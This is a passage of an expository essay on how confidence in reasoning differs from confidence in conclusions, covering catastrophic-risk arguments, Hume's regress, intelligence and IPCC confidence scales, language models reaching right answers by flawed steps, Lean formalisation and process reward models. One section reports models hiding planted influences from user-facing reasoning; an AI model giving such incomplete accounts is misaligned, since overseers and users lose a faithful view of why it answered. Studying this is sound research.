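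Agreement between the derivations can add further support, but how much depends on how they go wrong. If each is right 60% of the time, they fail independently, and a flawed one is equally likely to reach any of ten wrong answers, then two that agree are right about 96% of the time. If every flawed derivation leads to the same wrong answer, the figure falls to 69%. If the two also always fail together, agreement adds nothing to the original 60%.

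A direct check of the answer, such as substituting a solution back into the equation, can make the conclusion certain without anyone rereading the derivation. It also raises reasoning confidence, but often not by much. If the ten-step argument with a 60% chance of being valid has a fallback of 0.25, learning that the answer is right raises reasoning confidence to 86%. If the fallback is 0.8, reasoning confidence rises only to 65%, because flawed reasoning would probably have reached the right answer too.

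### When the argument is less certain than its result

Some arguments conclude that an event is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the total-probability formula to scientific estimates of catastrophic risks. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", they write

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report can supply only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of one in a million, which is almost all of the overall risk and about a thousand times the report's figure.

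The conclusion here, that no catastrophe will happen, deserves a confidence of about 99.9999%, while the argument for it deserves 99.9%. The conclusion is still more certain than the reasoning, as the coherence test requires. But this argument alone could not justify a confidence of 99.9999999%.

The chance of a serious flaw in an expert's argument may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Most retractions in the field were for honest errors, and many flawed papers never get retracted.

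One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Physicists had worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential safety analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give the argument a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the estimated annual risk.

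The argument had a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but anyone able to observe this must live on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk, below one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original. The safety case was therefore a kind of false positive solution, since its conclusion held up despite the flaw in its reasoning.

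An even more extreme estimate concerns the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, the main test case for Ord and colleagues. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes. With a probability that small, the first term of the formula is negligible, and the overall risk depends almost entirely on how likely the argument is to fail and how likely a disaster would be if it did.

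Ord and colleagues praise the written safety analysis by Mangano and Steven Giddings for preparing for such a failure. It gives three arguments, each covering part of the risk left by the one before. The first is that any black hole would decay quickly. The second, in case that is wrong, is that black holes probably couldn't shed their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have exposed any danger. The third, in case both are wrong, is that the survival of very dense stars shows that black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

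One objection to Ord and colleagues is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They accept this for moderate estimates. But when an argument's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, almost any estimate someone might make without it is higher, so doubting the argument raises the estimate. In the same way, doubting an argument for near-certainty lowers the estimate.

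P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that few people have any idea what value to give it, even though the result depends heavily on it. If it were one in a trillion instead of one in a thousand, the report's original estimate would hardly change. They make a similar point about dropping a pencil. No argument can completely prove that this won't destroy the world, but since there's no plausible way it could, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as risky. Their formula shows where an estimate is incomplete, but people who use it still have to argue for the missing value.

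### Hume's regress

If doubt about an argument should lower confidence in its conclusion, doubt about that doubt might seem to lower it again. David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that this process would destroy all belief. The rules of mathematics are infallible, but people make mistakes in applying them, so a person should treat even a finished calculation as only probable. Any estimate of how often one makes mistakes is also fallible, so it calls for another estimate, and so on without end. Hume thought each new doubt must weaken the first belief until "at last there remain nothing of the original probability". He added that nobody could live by this reasoning, because people by nature cannot help believing things.

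Repeated doubts about one's own reliability need not drive confidence to zero, because a calculation may be right even when the estimate of its reliability is wrong. Suppose each judgement has a 95% chance of being right if the judgement above it is right, and a 75% chance if it isn't. Starting from 95%, adding levels of doubt lowers confidence to 94%, then 93.8%, with smaller and smaller drops until it settles at 93.75%. Multiplying the original confidence by 0.95 at every level would take it below a half after 14 levels and eventually close to zero, but this leaves out the second term of the formula, which covers the cases where the judgement above is wrong.

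A second judgement can also raise confidence. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid made this objection, and *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (Millican, 2018) illustrates it with a quadratic equation. Someone who thinks he solves such equations correctly 95% of the time might check his records and find that the true figure is 97%. That discovery is fallible, but it still gives him reason to trust his solution more. Hume noted in the same section that a mathematician's confidence in a proof grows each time he goes over it, and again when his friends approve of it.

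Another objection, from Millican, is that nothing obliges anyone to keep assessing their own assessments. If a wrong solution would cost $1,000 and insurance is available, it makes sense to estimate one's reliability. At 95% reliability, the insurance is worth $50. It might also make sense to recheck the records behind that estimate. But hardly anyone has records of how well they estimate their own reliability, let alone of how well they judge those estimates. Without new information, there is no basis for a further level of doubt.

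Critics long treated the regress as an obvious failure, but Millican notes that most writers on it in recent decades find it at least partly or potentially defensible. Many of them hold that a responsible reasoner must assess every assessment. Even if they are right, Hume's conclusion also requires that repeated assessments keep lowering confidence without limit, and the formula doesn't support that.

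A judge can also be unsure about P(V) without having to lower it. Suppose a reader thinks a proof is equally likely to have a 50% or a 90% chance of being valid. The average is 70%, so with a fallback of 0.8, confidence in the conclusion should be 0.94, the same as if the reader had settled on 70%. The spread is a good reason to examine the proof again, but it doesn't change either confidence. Some institutions report something like this spread next to a probability and call it "confidence".

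### Two scales in intelligence, climate science and medicine

US intelligence analysts have to express the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the basis for that judgement. The rule is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Likelihood has seven bands, such as "unlikely" (20% to 45%) and "very likely" (80% to 95%). Confidence may depend on the "logic and evidentiary base" of a judgement, including the quantity and quality of source material. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to a National Intelligence University paper, this matters because senior officials had asked questions that showed they were confused when the two appeared together.

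The word "logic" brings this scale close to reasoning confidence, but the scale also covers the quality of sources, which is closer to confidence in the premises. An analyst who reasons perfectly from one unreliable informant would rightly report low confidence. ODNI also gives numbers only for likelihood. "Moderate confidence" doesn't predict that anything will happen at a particular rate, so nobody can check whether it is well calibrated.

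The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also uses two scales, confidence and likelihood. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define confidence by the quality and amount of evidence and by how far the evidence and the experts agree. It runs from "very low" to "very high", and they tell authors not to interpret it as a probability. Likelihood is a probability, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Authors who give a likelihood should normally have high confidence already, and they needn't state that confidence.

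Mastrandrea and colleagues describe confidence as the "validity of a finding". A finding is a conclusion, so this differs from reasoning confidence, although it sounds similar. Several independent lines of evidence can strongly support a finding even if one of them contains a mistake. The IPCC's previous scale was closer to reasoning confidence. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), which compares the two systems, confidence used to mean the "correctness of underlying data, models, or analyses", as judged by experts.

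When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to rate the cause and the effect separately. This advice comes closer to the distinction between reasoning and conclusion. For example, scientists could be nearly certain that sea levels would rise sharply if an ice sheet collapsed and still doubt that it will collapse. The conclusion that sea levels will rise sharply for this reason would then be doubtful, even though the step from cause to effect is secure.

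IPCC authors don't always keep the confidence and likelihood scales apart. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked contributors to the panel's reports what range of probabilities they thought a phrase such as "very unlikely" covered. They gave wider ranges when the phrase appeared with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although the official ranges are the same. This makes sense if low confidence means a spread of possible probabilities. But Kause and colleagues also cite interviews in which some authors said the scales were interchangeable, while others treated confidence as a judgement about the quality of the likelihood estimate.

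Many medical guideline writers use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. GRADE currently defines certainty as how certain one can be that a treatment's true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. This definition comes from *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017). *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues) reports that it has proved useful.

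Despite its name, GRADE's "certainty of evidence" rating measures confidence in a conclusion. Suppose trials suggest that a drug prevents about 5 deaths per 100 patients, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8. A panel could be very certain that the drug prevents some deaths and much less certain that it prevents at least 4 per 100. Both claims rest on the same trials and analysis, so the certainty differs only because the conclusions differ. GRADE's other rating, the strength of a recommendation, concerns what doctors and patients should do.

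### Whether people can keep the scales apart

Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), argue that "confidence" in intelligence work conflates how reliable the available evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much the estimate might change with further study. None of these is the same as probability. A card drawn from a shuffled deck has a one in two chance of being black and a one in thirteen chance of being an ace, and both estimates are equally well founded. Forecasters might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because excellent polls show a tie, or because they know nothing about the race.

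The difference can affect major decisions. In 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a nuclear reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But analysts couldn't find the other parts of such a programme, so Hayden gave the judgement "low confidence". Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required an imminent threat and he could not easily justify a strike with a low-confidence estimate.

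Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use such information by giving 223 national security professionals three scenarios, including a proposed raid to free hostages. They randomly varied the stated probability that the hostages were there (60% or 75%) and each of the three kinds of confidence. The probability, the amount of disagreement and the chance of learning more all affected support for going ahead. The effect of reliable evidence on support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but reliable evidence did affect other answers, such as whether the action would be hard to defend in public. The chance of learning more had its largest effect on whether respondents wanted to wait.

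In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their estimates on the three scales. They gave the same rating on all three only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed from question to question in consistent ways. For instance, they thought reasonable people could easily disagree about whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, but that they had plenty of reliable information about it and were unlikely to change their minds.

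These results suggest that people can treat probability and confidence as separate when asked about them separately. But the officials received ready-made ratings, and nobody knew the correct ratings for the online forecasts. Neither group had to find the bad step in an argument, which is much harder when the conclusion is true.

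## How often do language models reach right answers by flawed reasoning?

Confidence in an answer should exceed confidence in the reasoning by the probability of a false positive solution, which is a right answer reached by flawed reasoning. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of the 154 right answers (16%) came with flawed reasoning. An earlier study of mathematics problems found rates from under 5% at some difficulty levels to 30% at the hardest.

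### Solutions checked by hand

The mathematics figures come from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The researchers graded Minerva automatically by comparing its final answers with the official ones. To see what this missed, they also read its solutions to 100 questions from MATH, a set of school mathematics problems with five difficulty levels. They counted a solution as a false positive if its answer was right but its reasoning was incorrect or incomplete.

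Among Minerva's right answers, the rate of flawed reasoning was under 5% at difficulty levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. These numbers are rough. They are consistent with about 20 right answers per level, in which case the 30% represents six solutions and the true rate at level 5 could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%. The overall rate was 8%, lower than the simple average of the five levels (at least 11%), because it gives more weight to the easier levels, where Minerva was right more often.

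The share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning can rise with difficulty, even if such reasoning succeeds no more often on hard problems. Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 20% of the time. If 80% of solutions to an easy problem are valid, another 4% will reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, which is about 5% of all right answers. If only 20% of solutions to a hard problem are valid, another 16% will do so, which is 44% of all right answers. A model should therefore have less confidence in its reasoning on a hard problem, even after learning that its answer was right.

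### What happens with more attempts

Minerva's 62-billion-parameter version answered 27.6% of MATH questions correctly with one attempt each. With 256 attempts, it reached the right answer at least once on 84.5% of them. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined questions on which only one attempt had the right answer, and estimated that 30% of those solutions were false positives, meaning they reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. With false positives removed, they estimated that Minerva had solved more than 68% of the MATH questions.

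The more times a model attempts a problem, the more likely it is to reach the right answer at least once by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of guessing the right one at least once. If each flawed attempt had a 1% chance of being right, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 256 was right.

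Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied this effect in six open models, three of them general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised for mathematics. Human annotators checked solutions to problems from MATH, the AIME and Omni-MATH (a set of Olympiad-level problems) for four kinds of error.

| Error | Example with a right answer |
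|---|---|
| Jump in reasoning | A model lists seven steps, such as "derive a formula", carries out none of them, and then gives the answer 245 |
| Logical error | A model assumes three values of a polynomial, gets a total of 17, and calls it the maximum without ruling out anything larger |
| Calculation error | A model evaluates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847 |
| Conceptual error | A model misreads a tower of 24 powers of 24 as a tower of four |

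Accuracy rose with the number of attempts, whether the researchers checked only the answers or the reasoning as well. But the gap between the two measures persisted, so extra attempts didn't get rid of false positives. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right produced a much higher false positive rate than having a reward model choose one attempt.

The rate also rose with difficulty, as it had for Minerva. On the AIME problems, the general-purpose models had higher rates than the mathematical ones. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. So a large model's right answers can be less trustworthy than those of a smaller model with more suitable training.

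Wang and colleagues didn't test models trained to write long reasoning, which have since become standard. The physics study tested leading models from 2026 on much harder questions and still found false positives.

### Good ideas with wrong answers

Researchers sometimes report the opposite mismatch, in which a model seems to understand a problem but gets it wrong. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested this on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. One model attempted 160 puzzles three times each. A second model read only the reasoning and scored how well the first understood the underlying concept.

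In 38% of the 480 attempts, the score for understanding didn't match the correctness of the answer. This figure includes both right answers from flawed reasoning and wrong answers from apparently sound reasoning, so the first group could make up from almost none to 38% of the attempts.

Understanding a concept is also a weaker requirement than valid reasoning. Suppose a model correctly works out that it should fill every closed shape with red, then misses a square. Its reasoning shows that it understood the puzzle, but under the definition of valid reasoning used here, the wrong answer means that it made a mistake somewhere, either in the written reasoning or in copying the result into the grid. A teacher would still want to know whether a student had misunderstood the rule or applied it carelessly.

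### Why the rates are hard to compare

These studies measured different things, as did the physics study.

| Study | Solutions | Judge | What counted against the reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva's answers to MATH questions | Researchers | Incorrect or incomplete steps | 8% of right answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Six open models on three mathematics benchmarks | Human annotators | Four kinds of error, with some minor ones ignored | Higher rates on harder problems |
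| *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* | 480 attempts at grid puzzles | A language model | Poor understanding of the concept | 38% of all attempts, with mismatches in both directions |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three leading models on hard physics questions | Physicists and AI models | An error, but not merely a missing proof | 16% of right answers |

One difference between the reported rates is whether they are a share of correct answers or of all answers. The 24 false positives in the physics study were 16% of the correct answers but 10% of all solutions. In the study of school students described earlier, correct answers with flawed reasoning made up about 3% of the correct answers and 2% of all answers.

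The definition of a flaw can matter even more. Wang and colleagues counted the unproved maximum of 17 as a logical error. Yeadon and colleagues might have accepted it, because they didn't count a plausible claim as an error just because it lacked a proof. It also isn't always clear how to apply a single definition. Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, but they still classed the solution with the wrong value for ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as a false positive, although its answer was right.

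The difference between Minerva's 8% and the 16% in physics doesn't show that false positives have become more common since 2022, because the physics questions were much harder and the models and marking rules were different. In a fair comparison, the same judges would apply the same rules to several models' solutions to the same problems. Even then, a better model might have a lower rate simply because it solved more of the problems properly.

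### How flawed reasoning can precede a right answer

Some errors are harmless because the answer depends on only part of the result. The model that wrote 3.318 instead of 3.847 needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way. The model that misread the tower of powers needed only the last digit, and every even power of 24 ends in 6, so the tower's height made no difference. Flawed reasoning is even more likely to reach the right answer on multiple-choice questions, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

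Errors can also cancel, leaving a correct conclusion. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, constructed a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The incorrect product is negative at *x* = 0, but the proof wrongly claims that both of its factors are nonnegative and so still reaches the true conclusion.

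A model may also reach a right answer by remembering it. To test this in Minerva, Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 questions that it had answered correctly with the most agreement between attempts, and searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar text. None of the 250 closest matches contained any of the questions. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems, and Minerva did not clearly do better on the originals. Given both results, Minerva probably didn't rely mainly on memory for its right answers.

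Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, found more signs of recall in a newer model. They changed one number or symbol in well-known problems, then asked models to translate the problems and their proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. When the change was in the problem itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in 73% to 86% of the translations that clearly used one version or the other. It might have recalled the original problem or inferred it from the accompanying proof.

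A model can also do part of a calculation internally without writing it down, or correct a written mistake without mentioning it. Often the text doesn't show which happened. For example, a Llama model answered 245 with no working on a 2022 AIME question that was public well before the model's release. The model could have remembered the answer, worked it out internally or, especially if it had many attempts, been lucky.

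How confident a model should be in its conclusion depends on which of these explanations is true. A model that remembers the answer can remain confident after someone finds a mistake in its working, but one that guessed should become much less confident. A reader who sees only the flawed solution can't tell how confident the model should be.

### Reasoning that leaves out the real influence

Written reasoning can also look sensible while omitting what led to the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a 2026 experiment by Yüksel and colleagues, who planted signals that could influence the answers of twelve reasoning models. The models acknowledged the influence in 87.5% of cases in their internal "thinking" text, but in only 28.6% in the output meant for users. Someone who reads only that output will usually miss the influence, even if every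 step shown is correct.

Jeripity Venkata's experiment examined what happens to a model's reasoning when it changes its answer. Eight models, some of them versions of the same model with thinking on or off, received 200 factual questions along with a document containing a false answer. In one condition, the model answered before seeing the document. In another, it saw the document from the start but was told to answer from its own knowledge.

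In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer in one condition and rejected it in the other, though its reasoning hardly changed. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. For example, one document claimed that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, was a politician. In both conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned his astronomy, the comet he co-discovered and his guitar teaching, but in one it allowed that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim.

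This is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it appears. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which might have given the real reason for the different answers, since the two conditions gave the document different weight. The similarity measure also scores two texts as close when they discuss the same facts, even if they draw opposite conclusions. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became reliably less similar when its answer changed, but no model had more than 13 pairs with different answers, so the differences between models are uncertain.

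The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure questions, they gave slightly higher ratings when they had known the fact before seeing the document. Jeripity Venkata concludes that people monitoring a model should pay more attention to its confidence than to its argument. But prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence, which gives them little to rely on.

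Jeripity Venkata cites work from 2025 in which small changes to the input altered a model's reasoning but not its answer. If two explanations of the same answer conflict, at least one must be flawed, and checking only the answer would miss the flaw.

In the study of open models mentioned earlier, researchers removed half of the written reasoning steps and performance barely fell, according to Quanta Magazine. Many of the removed steps could have been correct but unnecessary, so this result doesn't show that they were wrong. Pavel Izmailov, a New York University researcher who also works with Anthropic, told Quanta that he doubts the methods used to train reasoning models encourage them to describe their reasoning faithfully.

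None of these results gives a rate of false positive solutions, because unfaithful reasoning can still be valid. If a model copies an answer from a hint and then writes a correct proof, the proof supports the answer even though it doesn't accurately describe how the model got it.

### Machine-checked theorems and their prose proofs

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof in Lean instead of relying on written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, resolving one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine reports that the result was formally checked in Lean. OpenAI also published a prose proof.

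The Lean check proves the theorem, but it doesn't show that the prose proof is correct. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write their faulty polynomial proof in Lean, it returned a working proof with the correct factorisation. In a second test, they gave it a correct proof about matrices, and it produced a valid Lean proof that used a different argument.

The task setup makes this predictable. The model is given a theorem to prove and a prose proof as a guide, and it revises its Lean proof until the computer accepts it. Nothing checks whether the final version follows the prose. If the prose proof contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

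Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the prose version bounds a function's derivatives up to some order using another function's derivatives up to four orders higher. The closest results in Lean need five extra orders because they rely on a different infinite sum. They therefore don't establish the prose version's stronger bound. An estimate involving fluid pressure also has a different bound and a different argument in Lean.

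These differences don't show that the prose is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that they do. The stronger bound could be correct but lack a machine-checked proof. They recommend that mathematicians review the prose as they would any other proof. A reader can therefore be certain of the theorem but unsure about an intermediate result that the prose uses to reach it.

They also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and a faithful translation has to resolve them. In the hierarchy they use, this problem is harder than any ordinary computational problem, including deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. But the result concerns the hardest possible cases, so we can't infer from it how often a model will mistranslate a typical proof.

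Gui and colleagues measured something closer to that rate. They made small changes to the prose proofs of competition and textbook problems and had seven models translate the results into Lean. A faithful translation would have kept the changes, including any mistakes they introduced. The five models that were general-purpose or designed to find proofs kept a changed number or symbol in only 6.3% of the cases where the outcome was clear. The two designed to translate proofs kept more, 41.8% and 26.1%, but still undid most of the changes. In one case, the changed proof had 4 rewritten as 5², and the translation used 2² instead.

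When Gui and colleagues deleted the justification for a step but kept its conclusion, the models supplied their own justification in most translations. This is useful for proving a theorem, but someone using the translation to check the prose would not learn that anything was missing. Gui and colleagues had asked for Lean code that would pass the computer's checks, so models might do better if told to preserve mistakes.

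If translating a prose proof into Lean often repairs its flaws, a successful translation supports the original reasoning little more than learning that the conclusion is true. As in the earlier ten-step example, knowing the conclusion is true may raise confidence in the reasoning only slightly if flawed arguments often reach the right answer.

The same issue arises with the 722 articles that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but argues that a certificate can't replace examining the argument oneself. He is partly concerned about understanding, because mathematicians develop their intuition by questioning proofs. Someone who needs only the result may not mind, but a mathematician who wants to use the method elsewhere needs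 the argument to work.

Researchers can check the argument as well as the theorem, though this takes more work. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, explain that Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. Their example is Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to match the other, and derives a contradiction. A much shorter Lean proof flips the triangle over and matches it with itself. Both proofs are valid, but the Lean proof doesn't test Euclid's reasoning.

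The Pistis system splits a prose proof into single claims and matches them, in order, to the steps of a formal proof. It also checks that any result a sentence cites is available in the formal proof before the matching step. Human experts judge whether each claim matches its step, and Lean then checks the whole formal proof. The formal version still can't copy the prose exactly, because Lean requires the steps that human authors leave for readers to fill in.

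Mao and colleagues applied Pistis to 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. They found at least 52 gaps in the proofs, including two places where the translated text cited the wrong proposition. A marker who required every necessary step would have to fail some of these famous proofs, even though the theorems are true.

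## Do process reward models measure correct steps or likely success?

Lean can check a theorem without checking the prose argument for it, whereas process reward models (PRMs) are meant to check the prose. They score each step of a written solution, usually between 0 and 1, and a low score should show where the reasoning goes wrong. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product of the scores is the model's reasoning confidence, at least for the written steps. But many PRMs are trained on labels that record how often solutions that begin with the same steps reach the right answer.

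### Human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For each main model, human annotators read solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly, to measure how many of the solutions contained an incorrect step.

Models with similar accuracy differed in how often their reasoning was flawed. A model trained on its own solutions that had right answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and about 20% of its solutions that reached the right answer contained a bad step. A model trained to imitate solutions written by people got 22.3% wrong, but only about 11% of its solutions that reached the right answer contained a bad step. These rates are rough because the annotators often disagreed.

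The lowest rate, 3.4%, came from a model trained with an outcome reward model, though the best result with a PRM was almost the same (3.5%). The best earlier system had a rate of 14.0%. The outcome reward model gave a score after every step, and each step's training label was whether the finished solution had the right answer. Even so, its scores agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with those labels. This is probably because on easy problems a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer, so checking the steps is a good way to predict the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to GSM8K.

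In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a large set of human labels for steps in solutions to the harder MATH problems. Annotators rated each step good, neutral or bad. On these problems, a PRM trained on the labels was clearly better than an outcome reward model at picking solutions with right answers. But the labels are expensive because annotators have to understand the mathematics.

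### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to label steps without human annotators. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimated it as follows:

1. Take a problem with a known answer, and a solution divided into steps.
2. Cut the solution off after the step that needs a label.
3. Have a language model, called the completer, continue from there *N* times. Each continuation is a rollout.
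4. Count the rollouts that end in the known answer, and call this number *k*.

The soft label is *k*/*N*, the fraction of rollouts that succeed. The hard label is 1 ("correct") if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 if they all fail. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight rollouts per step to label about 440,000 solutions, and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

Suppose a problem asks how many pencils a shop has if there are 12 boxes of 15 and 20 loose pencils. A solution begins "12 × 15 = 170", but the product is 180. In seven of eight rollouts, the completer corrects the mistake and reaches the right total, 200. In the eighth, it continues from 170 and gets 190. The wrong step therefore gets a soft label of 7/8, or 0.875, and a hard label of 1, although a human annotator would mark it as wrong.

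A step's rollout label depends on the completer's ability as well as on the step. If a problem is so hard that the completer reaches the right answer from a correct step only one time in 20, all eight rollouts will fail about 66% of the time, and the step will get a hard label of 0. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in five, that step will get a hard label of 1 about 83% of the time.

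### Conclusion confidence before there is a conclusion

The soft label estimates the probability that a particular completer will reach the correct final answer, given the problem and the steps so far. It is therefore a measure of confidence in the conclusion, taken partway through the solution.

In a finished mathematics solution, conclusion confidence can't rationally be lower than reasoning confidence. Partway through, it can be, because the completer can still make mistakes. A correct first step on a very hard problem might have a 5% chance of leading to the right answer, while the wrong product in the pencil problem has about an 88% chance. Someone who knew which steps were correct would give the correct first step a reasoning confidence of 100% and the wrong product zero.

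After the last step, the solution already has its answer, so there is nothing left to sample. The label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, as for an outcome reward model. A false positive solution therefore gets a label of 1 for its last step, however bad the earlier reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues also trained their outcome reward model on much the same target at every earlier step. They labelled each step by the outcome of one finished solution, while Wang, Li and colleagues sampled eight endings for each. Sampling more endings makes the estimate of success more precise, but it still doesn't measure whether the step is correct.

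### The Qwen team's comparison

The Qwen team at Alibaba ran into this problem while building its own PRMs. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team first followed the Math-Shepherd recipe, using about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each. The resulting PRMs were poor at finding errors and no better than a majority vote at choosing answers.

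To find out why, the team trained PRMs on labels from three sources: rollouts, a large language model asked to judge each step, and the human annotators of PRM800K. They then gave each PRM two tests.

ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find errors. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by various language models, to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. A PRM is counted as correct on a flawed solution only if it identifies the same step, and on a flawless one only if it flags nothing. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two groups, so a PRM that never flagged anything would score zero. For example, the PRM trained on human labels was correct on 29.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and 86.3% of the flawless ones, which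 gives an F1 of 44.3.

In the other test, best-of-eight, a language model writes eight solutions to a problem and the PRM chooses one, which is scored only on its final answer. The team averaged the results over seven sets of problems.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
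| Language model as judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data, but Qwen's rollout labels gave better results at best-of-eight. The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they used the same solutions and differed only in the labels.

Rollout labels did worst on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels (74.0 against 68.2), but on Omni-MATH its F1 was much lower (19.8 against 44.3). This fits the explanation suggested above for Uesato and colleagues' GSM8K result. When a capable completer works on easy problems, correct steps nearly always lead to right answers, so success is a good stand-in for correctness, but it becomes a worse one as problems get harder.

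The reversal at best-of-eight was small, and a majority vote scored 66.2%, beating all four PRMs. Later results suggest that this test barely distinguishes between PRMs. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ran best-of-eight on three sets of problems with six published PRMs whose F1 scores on ProcessBench range from 26.6 to 73.5. Average accuracy was between 60.0% and 60.8% with every PRM.

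### Why the two tests disagree

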